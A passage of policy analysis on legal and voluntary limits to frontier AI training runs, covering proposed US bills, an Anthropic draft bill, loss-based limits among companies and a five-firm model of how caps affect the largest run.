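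Other proposals would allow intervention only in emergencies. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A draft bill circulated by Anthropic is narrower than Amodei's proposal. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only a federal judge could order a suspension, and only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Powers like these are unlikely to stop a run merely because it is large.

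Even a strict cap lowers an upper bound only a little while its adoption is uncertain. In the five-firm model with independent plans, if there is a 50% chance that a law will keep every run below 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the 95th percentile of the largest run falls only from 8.5 × 10^27 to 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is because the bound must still cover the half of cases without a law.

Companies could also agree on limits among themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but pointed out drawbacks. Kaplan also noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

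That omission matters a great deal for the largest run. As algorithms improved, companies would need less compute to reach a fixed loss limit, so their pretraining runs might shrink. But they could keep adding reinforcement learning without affecting the measured loss, so total training compute could keep growing.

An agreement to limit training runs can fail if even one company refuses to comply, because one company is enough to set a record. In the five-firm model, the chance that the largest run exceeds 10^27 FLOP is 97% without any limits. If four firms agree to stay below that level and the fifth does not, the chance is still 50%, and the 95th percentile for the largest run is 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all backed a slower pace in September 2026, but that does not commit any of them to a specific limit. A US law or an agreement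 among these companies would also leave developers in China free to train larger models.
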